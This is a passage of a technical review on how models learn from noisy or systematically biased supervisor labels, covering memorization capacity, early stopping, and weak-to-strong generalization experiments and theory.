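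The task may provide a simpler explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it. No two correct sums share both a first number and an answer, because they would then share the second number too. So if a network starts by learning which answers tend to go with which first number, fitting one correct sum doesn't help it fit another. But a wrong label often has the same first number and answer as a correct sum in the training set. With 30% of the labels wrong, a wrong label shares this pair with 0.5 other training examples on average, and a correct label with only 0.15. Early in training, these simple associations could therefore help the network fit wrong labels more than correct ones, and the difference would be larger when fewer labels are wrong.

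Liu and Lu also report the reversed order on MNIST, but this evidence is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one epoch. A network that misclassifies 97.1% of images and spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other nine digits would match 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance. One epoch later, the network matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones, so the usual order had returned.

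The arithmetic result doesn't have this problem, since chance there is below 1%. But the networks used the whole training set to compute every step. Most developers use small batches, as Baygorrea and Gomes did. Liu and Lu expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each one contains different wrong labels.

### When early stopping gains nothing

Fitting the exceptions after learning the rule doesn't always make a network worse. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 photographs of cars that they labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Smaller and shallower networks became worse at telling new cats from dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had fitted every random label, and stopping them earlier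 brought no visible benefit. The same happened when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars.

They also found an exact condition for a simpler student, a kernel method with fixed features. One part of the kernel, with strength $\mu_1$, learns the shared rule, and another, with strength $\mu_\star$, provides room to fit individual labels. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, early stopping helps only when

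$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The threshold is about 1.03 with 10% random labels, 0.83 with 20% and 0.44 with 50%, so early stopping helps with more kernels when the labels are noisier. The part that stores exceptions also acts like a ridge penalty, as the low-variance tail did in linear regression. If that penalty is already large enough, stopping early only shrinks the signal further.

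The network results are hard to reconcile with the sharp declines that Wen and colleagues saw in ResNets. One difference is that half of the random labels on cats and dogs are right by chance, so 20% random labels means only 10% wrong ones, but Wen and colleagues saw accuracy fall even with 10% wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's theory shows that training to the end can be best, but it does not explain how a deep network would meet the condition.

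### How much a language model can store

A model that ran out of room could not memorize its supervisor's mistakes, however long it trained. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small language models on random sequences of tokens, the units of text they process. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits of information and no pattern to learn. The better a trained model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits someone with the model needs to write it down, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored.

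The total amount stored grew with the size of the training set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised this amount by less than 10%.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text, which has patterns to learn. Performance on new text was worst when the information in the training set roughly matched the model's capacity. Once the data exceeded that capacity, performance improved quickly and the models stored less about each passage. One theory is that a full model can only keep improving by finding what its examples have in common.

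Pretraining usually goes far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token.

A supervisor's labels take up much less room. Suppose a supervisor gives 100,000 pass-or-fail labels and gets 10% of them wrong at random. The information needed to record which ones are wrong is

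$$100{,}000\left(-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9\right) \approx 47{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

The 8-billion-parameter model has room for about 600,000 times as much. This estimate extrapolates a long way, because the models in the capacity experiments had at most 20 million parameters. But even if it is too high by a factor of a thousand, a large model has enough room to memorize these errors. Whether it does depends in practice on how many times it trains on the labels, how large its training steps are, and when training stops.

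The length grader's mistakes take up even less room than random ones, because a single rule, "pass long answers", describes all of them, however many there are.

### The race between memorizing and generalizing

Spare capacity also makes memorizing faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on random labels and found that the time they needed depended mostly on $f$, the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels would fill. Over the range they measured, the number of epochs was about

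$$12\,e^{11.1 f}.$$

A model that needs half of its capacity for the labels would take about 3,100 epochs. Doubling the number of parameters halves $f$ and cuts the time to about 190 epochs. (Capacity in this set-up was only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the 3.6 figure is not universal.)

Song and Ye compared these times with how long the same models took to learn division modulo a prime number from correct examples. The smaller models learned the rule before they could have memorized an equally large set of random labels. Larger models memorized the training examples first and learned the rule later, a delay called *grokking*. The model size at which the two times were equal predicted fairly well the size at which this delay began, which was about a third smaller. For the largest primes they tested, which also gave the largest training sets, no model size consistently memorized first.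 This suggests that more data favours learning the rule first, but the division examples contained no mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a supervisor's errors.

In one experiment, larger models memorized the examples and never learned the rule. *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) trained transformers on single-digit sums and held out the four that combine 5 and 7. A model with about 1,500 parameters solved all four, while models with between 5,000 and 10 million parameters solved none. Four sums are weak evidence, though, and the smallest model almost always failed on numbers above nine.

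*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger language models also memorize text faster, even when every model uses the same learning rate. They generally memorized more of their training data before their predictions on new text began to get worse, so a developer who watches only for that decline could miss a lot of memorization.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) continued training language models of several sizes on 200 documents. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the documents on average. Two models with 70 billion parameters had memorized 47% and 67%. A model with 405 billion parameters memorized more slowly than the 70-billion ones, probably because every model had the same training settings.

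### Fine-tuning on noisy labels

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The larger ones generally did better on the test and predicted new text better early on, but their predictions deteriorated faster when training continued too long. They also worked best with smaller learning rates. According to *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), work on memorization in fine-tuned models is sparse, and there are few quantitative laws for this stage of training.

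Wrong labels do much more damage than errors in the input. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three models on classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions and translating into French. The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples with wrong labels, typos or grammatical mistakes. The table shows accuracy on the reviews.

| Model | Clean data | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% with typing errors |
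|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

This difference makes sense because a review with a few misspelled words still has the right label. With 40% wrong labels, Qwen2 scored close to the 60% a student would get by copying its supervisor's label frequencies.

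The evidence on size is mixed. On reviews, the largest model's score fell the least, but Qwen2's fell more than the smaller GPT-2's. On question answering, the larger models' scores generally fell more. Some of the results look like chance. Llama-2 did better on reviews with 30% wrong labels than with none, and its score on question answering fell from 86 to 52 with 30% wrong answers but only to 74 with 40%.

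The researchers fine-tuned the two larger models with *low-rank* updates, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of added ones. In a test on GPT-2 with 40% wrong labels, low-rank updates gave 73.9% accuracy and full fine-tuning gave 75.5%, even though training fewer weights might be expected to limit memorizing. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues that found such methods more robust to label noise.

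The earlier calculation suggests why a low-rank update may not prevent a model from memorizing wrong labels. A rank-8 update to a single $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ weight matrix has 65,536 parameters. If each can store 3.6 bits, the update can hold about 236,000 bits, five times what the 100,000 noisy labels require. Low-rank updates could still help by slowing memorization.

### Stopping early with the supervisor's own labels

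To stop training at the right moment, a developer has to notice when the student starts to get worse. Developers usually set aside some labelled examples for validation and keep the version of the student that does best on them. If all the labels come from the same supervisor, the validation labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels.

Validating on noisy labels is not much of a problem when the mistakes are random. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that accuracy on held-out noisy labels is an unbiased estimate of how often a student would match the supervisor on new inputs. Simple random errors don't change how students rank on average, so the version that best matches the supervisor is also the most accurate. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2024) likewise found that validating on noisy labels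 gives near-optimal results in many typical settings.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, an early-stopping method that needs no validation labels. It tracks how many of the student's predictions on the training set change from one epoch to the next. That number tends to reach a low just before the student starts to memorize many wrong labels, so the method stops training there. Baygorrea and Gomes tested both approaches on MNIST with random label errors. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each one lost compared with stopping at the best epoch.

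| Wrong labels | No early stopping | 500 noisy validation labels | 5,000 noisy validation labels | Label Wave, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 52.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 66.3 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

When a supervisor's errors are systematic, validating on its labels can select the wrong version of the student. Suppose a student trained on the length grader's labels first learns to pass right answers, and later to pass answers that are right or long. The later version matches more of the held-out labels, so the developer keeps it instead of the correct one. Label Wave would probably not help, because it detects signs that the student is memorizing exceptions, and this student only learned one more rule.

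A few trusted labels would solve the problem in this example. One answer in ten is long and wrong, so 50 random answers with correct labels have a 99.5% chance of including at least one that reveals the later version's mistake. But this only works if an earlier, better version exists. There may not be one, because length is easy to detect and a student may learn to reward it before it can tell whether an answer is right.

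## Which supervisor errors a pretrained student can filter out

A pretrained student may be able to tell right answers from wrong ones before it sees its supervisor's labels. Training then only has to draw out that ability, so the student can become more accurate than the supervisor. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*, and theorists have been trying to explain it since OpenAI reported it in language models in 2023. Much of the explanation depends on which of the supervisor's mistakes the student's internal features can represent.

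### Splitting the supervisor's error in two

Suppose pretraining has fixed the student's features and training only adjusts the weight on each one, as when developers train just the last layer of a network. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of functions the student can produce this way. If the correct scores are $f$ and the supervisor's scores are $g = f + e$, a student with unlimited labels and squared loss learns the function in $\mathcal S$ closest to $g$.

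Any function splits into a part inside $\mathcal S$ and a part at right angles to everything in $\mathcal S$. Let $P$ keep the inside part and $Q$ the outside part, and let $\|h\|^2$ be the average square of $h$ over all inputs. The student learns $Pg = Pf + Pe$, so its error is

$$Pg - f = Pe - Qf.$$

The two pieces are at right angles, so their squares add up:

$$\text{student's risk} = A + \|Pe\|^2, \qquad A = \|Qf\|^2.$$

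*Risk* here means the average squared error against the correct scores. $A$ is the student's floor, the risk it would have after training on unlimited correct labels. The supervisor's own risk is $\|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$, so the student's gain over its supervisor is

$$\|Qe\|^2 - A.$$

A pretrained student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest, but it also loses the part of the truth that it cannot represent.

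Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5, with 4 along one direction and 1 along another. The student can express only one of these directions, and it picks up only the error in that direction, which adds to a minimum risk of 2. If that error is the smaller one, the student's risk is 2 + 1 = 3 and it beats its supervisor, but if it is the larger one, the risk is 2 + 4 = 6 and the student does worse. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether the student will improve on it.

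The same calculation works for the mis-clicker and the length grader. If a pass is scored as +1 and a fail as −1, every mistake has a squared error of 4, so each grader's risk is 0.4. The table shows the risk after unlimited labels for students that can use different features.

| Features the student can use | Floor $A$ | Risk with the mis-clicker | Risk with the length grader | Passes long wrong answers after the length grader? |
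|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Correctness | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | No |
| Correctness and length | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Correctness, length and their combination | 0 | 0.04 | 0.40 | Yes |

Random errors lie almost entirely outside $\mathcal S$, however rich the student is, because no feature of an answer predicts a mis-click. The remaining 0.04 arises because the labels for right answers average 0.8 rather than 1, a difference that never changes a verdict. The length grader's error depends only on the answer, so a student with the right features can express all of it.

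### What this implies for size

Adding features to a student can only lower its floor, and can only increase the share of the supervisor's error that it reproduces. In the table, adding a correctness feature to a student that has only a length feature cuts its risk with the length grader from 1.20 to 0.24. Once a student has the correctness feature, every further feature raises its risk. So expressiveness alone doesn't protect a student from its supervisor's systematic errors, and past some point it makes the student more vulnerable to them.

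A larger pretrained model, though, has different features from the smaller model, not just more of them. It may represent correctness more directly and the supervisor's confusions less directly, in which case both parts of its risk fall. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat the quality of a model's features as the main difference between weak and strong models. When data were scarce in their experiments, a less expressive model learned better features than a more expressive one, and they argue that the less expressive model should then count as the strong model.

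Charikar and colleagues also proved an earlier version of the identity. If the student can express the truth, so that $A = 0$, its gain is at least its *misfit*, the average squared difference between its scores and the supervisor's. This holds whenever $\mathcal S$ is convex, meaning that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in it. If the student can only come within a small squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the guarantee weakens by a term of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and another that shrinks as the number of labels grows. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the measured gain closely matched the misfit.

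The result is potentially useful because a developer can measure misfit without any correct labels, but it depends on the student being able to express the truth. In the general case, the misfit is $\|Qe + Qf\|^2$, so a student's outputs may differ from its supervisor's because the student filters out the supervisor's mistakes or because it cannot express what the supervisor got right. In the first row of the table, the misfit is large and the student is much worse than its supervisor.

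### Mistakes that the student cannot fit separately

The projection describes students that fit weights on fixed features under squared loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers by a different argument. In its analysis, the student improves when copying a mistake would also make it get similar, correctly labelled examples wrong.

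One example of a flawed supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if they tie. A student that only counts words can reproduce every label, including the mistakes, by putting a large weight on each of those two words and none on any other. It then learns nothing about the unlabeled reviews. A student that uses features from a pretrained language model has more trouble copying the rule, because those features reflect what a review means, and a review that uses "incredible" sarcastically resembles other negative reviews.

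The formal condition uses *neighbours*, such as paraphrases of the same review. Within one true class, let $G$ be the examples with correct labels and $B$ those with wrong ones. Take any sizeable group $U$ of examples in $G$ that some version of the student could classify correctly, along with all their neighbours. The data *expand* by a factor $c$ if the neighbours $N(U)$ of every such group satisfy

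$$P(N(U) \mid B) > c\,P(U \mid G).$$

In words, the correctly labelled examples must have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. Let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate in the class, $d$ the share of its labels that the student contradicts, and $\nu$ the share of examples for which the student's answer changes between neighbours. The main bound in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is then

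$$\text{student's error rate} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac32 c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\nu,$$

provided $d$ and $\nu$ are not too large. If the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, the student contradicts 10% of its labels, $c = 1$ and $\nu = 0$, the student's error rate is at most 5%.

In the length grader example, the student is protected from the grader's mistake by having to treat similar answers alike. Suppose the neighbours of an answer are longer and shorter versions with the same content, and the student always gives them the same verdict. It then has to pass or fail long and short wrong answers together. Failing them all contradicts 100 of the grader's labels and passing them all contradicts 400, so the student that best fits the labels fails them all. But a student that can give long and short versions different verdicts can fit every label, so fitting the labels does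 not stop it from learning the grader's mistake.

Lang and colleagues prove more generally that the expansion condition fails if the student can match the supervisor on every labelled input. They point out that a richer student may contradict fewer labels, which tightens the bound, but may also reduce expansion, which loosens it. This is the same trade-off as between $A$ and $\|Pe\|^2$.

They also measured expansion on the film reviews, using paraphrases written by a language model. The student's error rates are the worst of five training runs.

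| True class | Measured expansion | Rule's error rate | Student's disagreement with the rule | Bound on the student's error | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones, in line with the bounds. This is encouraging for the theory, but it is one small experiment, and the heuristic search for the least-expanding group could have missed one that expands even less. Computing the bound also required correct labels.

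### Weaker fitting

A student that could copy its supervisor may still not do so if it is trained with a constraint such as a ridge penalty, which shrinks low-variance directions the most. Suppose the correct scores lie along a direction with variance 1 and have an average square of 1, and the supervisor's squared error is 0.1. If that error lies along a direction with variance 0.01, a penalty that keeps 91% of the signal keeps only 9% of the error, and the student's risk is about 0.009. If the error instead lies along another direction with variance 1, the student's risk is about 0.091, only slightly below the supervisor's 0.1.

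Moniri and Hassani showed in 2025 that a linear student can surpass its supervisor in this way if the supervisor was trained with too small a penalty. A penalty can also produce gains by accident. In an example from Li and Cai, the student halves every score it learns. If the correct score is 1 and the supervisor gives 2, the student correctly gives 1. If it had been trained on the correct score, it would have given 0.5.

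Stopping early works in much the same way, because gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a set-up that Medvedev and colleagues introduced in 2025. The supervisor and the student are two-layer networks whose hidden units are random and stay fixed. The supervisor has a limited number of units and trains perfectly on correct labels, so all of its error comes from its size. The student is infinitely wide and learns from the supervisor's scores. After training for time $t$, it has learned a fraction

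$$1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$$

of the supervisor's pattern along direction $i$, where $\psi_i$ measures how strongly the student's features represent that direction. If the truth is a simple pattern, the student can learn it almost completely while barely starting on the more complex patterns that contain much of the supervisor's error.

When training stops at the best time, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01, up to a constant factor. Medvedev and colleagues proved that no stopping time can do better than the square, and Oliveira and Paquette show that networks with ReLU units reach it, using an approximation that closely matches their simulations. If the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, the parts may need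 different stopping times, and the improvement can be smaller. If training never stops, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly.

These results assume that the supervisor's mistakes are mostly more complex than the truth, so the student's preference for simple patterns removes them. A bias towards length would probably survive, because it is simpler than a judgement about whether a proof is valid.

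### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

Most explanations of weak-to-strong generalization give the student some advantage, such as better features or a better penalty. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student with no such advantage. The supervisor and student are linear models with the same $p$ features, and each ends training with the smallest-norm weights that fit its training data exactly. The supervisor learns from noisy labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's scores on $m$ new inputs.

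If $m$ is at least $p$, the student copies the supervisor exactly. If $m$ is smaller, it keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that its $m$ inputs span. When all directions have equal variance, this shrinks everything evenly, and the student's average risk is

$$\frac mp \times \text{supervisor's risk} + \left(1-\frac mp\right) \times \text{risk of always predicting zero}.$$

A student like this improves only on a supervisor that is worse than predicting zero. When the variances are unequal, the student keeps more of the high-variance directions, where the supervisor's weights may contain more signal relative to noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the variance of direction $i$ fall as $i^{-a}$. For $a$ between 1 and 2, the student beats its supervisor in the large-$p$ limit whenever $m/p$ is fixed below one. For $a$ between 2 and about 2.4, $m/p$ must also exceed a threshold.

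In simulations with 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 labels, the gain appeared at about 17 supervisor labels for $a = 1.8$ and at about 38 for $a = 2.2$. It disappeared as $m$ approached 400. So a student with no advantage in capacity can surpass its supervisor, but it mostly filters out noise that the supervisor picked up from its own small training set. A bias in a high-variance direction would pass to the student nearly intact.

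They also study networks with random hidden units, where the student has to be wider than its supervisor to improve at all. If the supervisor labels more examples than there are input directions, a student that is too wide starts to copy the supervisor's mistakes, and as it gets wider it eventually copies the supervisor exactly. If there are fewer labels than that, but at least twice as many as there are directions that carry signal, extra width helps once it passes a threshold. So in this model, a larger student is most at risk of imitating its supervisor when labels are plentiful.

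### Learning a hard feature from easy examples

Benign overfitting can also help a student overcome its supervisor's errors. Wu and Sahai (2025) studied smallest-norm students with more expressive features than their supervisors and found that, depending on the set-up, the student either classifies almost perfectly or does no better than guessing.

Those students have fixed features, but the student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) learns its features during training. Each input is like an image with an easy clue to its class, a hard clue, or both, plus random background. A dog's face could be the easy clue and its tail the hard one. The supervisor is a linear network, which can't use the hard clue because the clue comes in opposite forms that cancel out. It is therefore wrong half the time on images with only the hard clue. The student is a two-layer network that can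 use both clues.

The student can learn the hard clue from images that contain both clues, because the supervisor uses the easy one to label them correctly. Suppose 500 images show a tail and 400 of them also show a face. The supervisor labels nearly all of the 400 correctly and about half of the other 100, so about 90% of the images with tails have the right label. The supervisor's mistakes depend on the background, so they are random to a student that looks only at tails.

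Oh and colleagues find that the outcome depends on the amount of data. When data are scarce, the student fits every label, and this overfitting is benign only above a certain number of examples. When data are abundant, the student's error on new images falls almost to zero while its predictions still contradict many of the wrong labels. In their experiments, training the student until it fitted those labels too raised its error back to near the supervisor's. The mechanism also requires far more images with both clues than images with only the hard one. For instance, if human raters can judge only short proofs, a student could learn from them what makes long proofs valid only if the same signs of validity appear in short ones.

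### Spurious correlations and shared blind spots

Supervisors often learn shortcuts from unbalanced data. In one standard set of bird photographs, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a model can partly rely on the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask what happens when such a model supervises a stronger one. They call the untypical examples, such as land birds over water, the minority group. Let its share be $\eta_\ell$ in the supervisor's training data, $\eta_u$ in the data that the supervisor labels for the student, and one half in the test data. If the two models represent backgrounds in completely different ways and the student has plenty of labels, their errors are proportional to

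$$\text{supervisor: } k + \left(\tfrac12-\eta_\ell\right)^2 R, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 R.$$

$R$ measures how different the two groups look to the supervisor, and $k$, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of backgrounds is. If $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, the student always does better than the supervisor. But with $\eta_\ell = 0.4$, $\eta_u = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, the supervisor's error is $2 + 0.01R$ and the student's is $1 + 0.09R$. The student then does worse once $R$ exceeds 12.5, and extra labels from the supervisor do not help.

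The researchers tested this on four image data sets with up to ten pairs of pretrained models. When the supervisor was trained on unbalanced data, the student's average gain was positive if its own data were equally unbalanced, and shrank as they became more balanced. This is surprising because balancing the data is a common remedy for shortcuts. A likely reason is that more balanced data contain more examples on which the supervisor is unreliable. The researchers also retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes it less for not fitting labels it confidently rejects. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

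The theory makes the optimistic assumption that both models can express the truth and that the supervisor's errors come from training on a limited number of noisy labels. It does not cover a supervisor that would keep using the shortcut with unlimited data.

The gain also shrinks as the two models' features become more alike. In the formula, the student's 1 becomes $1+s$, where $s$ measures the overlap between their representations of backgrounds. More generally, the projection identity implies that any error the student's features can express passes through to the student. Models that learn from similar data may well share features, and the panels of AI judges described earlier had strongly correlated errors even when the judges came from different companies. If a student already tends toward the same wrong answers as its supervisor, its prior knowledge won't help it filter them out.

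### Why some correct labels are necessary

Li and Cai prove that a developer can't, in general, detect these problems by comparing supervisors and students on unlabelled data. In their example, each input consists of three independent coin flips $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth +1 or −1, and the student can use only $u$ and $z$. One supervisor gives the score $2u + z + v$, from which the student learns $2u + z$. The correct score is $\tfrac12u + v$ in one world and $-\tfrac12u - v$ in the other.

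| Correct score | Supervisor's risk | Student's risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | Use the supervisor |
| $-\tfrac12u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | Train the student |

The inputs, the supervisor's scores and the student's scores are the same in both worlds, so no method can tell the worlds apart using unlabelled data, however much there is. Any method that decides without correct labels will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two. The supervisor is very inaccurate in both, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

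Adding supervisors doesn't expose a mistake they all share. If the truth is $f$ and every supervisor makes the same mistake $h$, their scores are identical to those that supervisors without that mistake would give if the truth were $f + h$. Disagreements between supervisors reveal only how their errors differ.

Correct labels can show whether a student is better than its supervisor, and the number needed can be modest. That number grows with the variance of the noise in the correct labels and with the inverse square of the difference in risk between student and supervisor, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many labels. It does not depend directly on how many features the student has. But the labels have to cover the inputs where the supervisor is wrong. If those make up 0.1% of inputs, a random sample of 1,000 correctly labeled inputs has a 37% chance of including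 none of them.

Li and Cai's analysis covers only linear students and squared loss, and all of their experiments use synthetic data. These limits don't weaken the impossibility result much, because more complicated students would not make the two worlds easier to tell apart.

### Does a strong enough student always end up imitating?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) that the effect must disappear in the limit. A very strong student should be able to model its weak supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. Given enough labels, the student should learn to imitate the supervisor, because predicting what the supervisor would say fits the labels better than any other hypothesis.

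Demski gives a counterexample to the simplest version of this argument. A supervisor is unsure whether a coin always lands heads or always lands tails, and it generates each flip separately, so its sequence mixes heads and tails. A student with the same two hypotheses cannot predict this sequence, because neither hypothesis allows a mixture. He concludes that a student must be much stronger than its supervisor to imitate it, much as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to emulate one. A commenter objected that the supervisor, taken as a whole, would never produce a mixed sequence. The example is also a weak defence in practice, since a neural network that outputs probabilities can easily give heads and tails 50% each.

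The theorems support Demski's conclusion when the student can represent the supervisor's labels, has enough of them, and trains until it fits them as well as it can. The projection identity then gives a gain of at most zero, because the supervisor's error lies entirely within $\mathcal S$. Lang and colleagues' condition fails, Zeinalpour and Najafi's student becomes an exact copy of the supervisor, and so does Oliveira and Paquette's if it never stops training. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite some evidence from language models. In a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, adding examples labelled by a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student had much more capacity.

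Random errors are less worrying, because a student that imitates the label frequencies of a supervisor who sometimes mis-clicks still gives the correct label the highest probability. A small model used as a supervisor usually gives the same label every time it sees the same input, so a student with enough capacity and data could learn to predict nearly all of its mistakes, including those that look random to a weaker student.

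The argument is weakest where Demski applies it to size alone. He expects that as the gap between the two models grows, the student will eventually learn to mimic its supervisor, at least for some amount of training data. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's model, though, a wider student with a limited number of labels can keep improving. A better pretrained student may also need fewer labels to learn the task, so the developer can stop long before imitation begins. The linear theories don't predict how many labels it takes for a large language model to start imitating its supervisor, so that number has to be measured.

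Demski raises two other problems that can arise even with limited labels. If the student's pretraining data contain a lot of text written by the supervisor or similar models, the student can already imitate them, and a few labels could be enough to trigger that imitation. And if weak-to-strong generalization works by drawing out abilities the student learned from human text, the student may be limited to roughly the best human performance in that text, though Demski allows that a network's built-in bias toward certain solutions might take it somewhat further.

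Demski proposes treating each of the supervisor's labels as weak evidence and limiting their total influence, however many there are. The student could then learn the broad pattern without becoming confident in the details. He admits that he hasn't worked out the formal details, but early stopping and small label sets already do something similar. The limit is hard to choose because it must be high enough for the student to learn the task but too low for it to learn the supervisor's mistakes. The student may need so little evidence to learn a simple bias, like the length grader's, that no limit would let it learn the task without the bias.

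## Experiments in which small models supervise large ones

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI set out to measure what happens when a supervisor is less capable than its student. They were interested in people supervising models that surpass them, but had no such models to test. In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, the paper whose title Demski's essay shares, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues therefore used a small language model in place of the person. Each experiment had three steps:

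1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of a data set. This model became the supervisor, and its predictions on the other half became the training labels.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well the student could have done. They called its accuracy the ceiling.

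The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

A student with a PGR of 0 performs no better than its supervisor, and a student with a PGR of 1 performs as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

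In one of the smaller experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for two newer networks that had learned their features without labels.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The ViT's PGR is 7.6/18.3. The ViT is the more accurate of the two students, but its PGR is lower because correct labels would have helped it much more. So when PGR falls as students get larger, their accuracy may still be rising.

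### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The students learned three kinds of task. The first was to answer yes-or-no questions from 22 standard language data sets, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The second was to find the best next move in chess puzzles. The third was to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater had preferred, using data that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT. A model trained on this third task is called a *reward model*, and developers use its predictions as scores when they train a chatbot.

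| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low |

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every case. But the results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues did not determine why. The "correct" labels in that task were the raters' own choices, so the experiment counted a student as wrong if it disagreed with a rater's mistake.

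A student can also have a positive PGR even though training made it worse. The models had seen many chess games during pretraining, so they could solve some puzzles without further training. After training on the labels of a much smaller supervisor, some large students solved fewer puzzles than before. They still had a positive PGR if they beat the supervisor, because PGR doesn't compare a student's performance before and after this training.

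### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues also measured how often student models agreed with their supervisors on new inputs. Larger students agreed less, especially where the supervisor was wrong, even though they had more capacity and were trained to imitate the supervisors' labels. This trend appeared on language tasks and in reward modelling, and overall agreement also fell with student size on chess.

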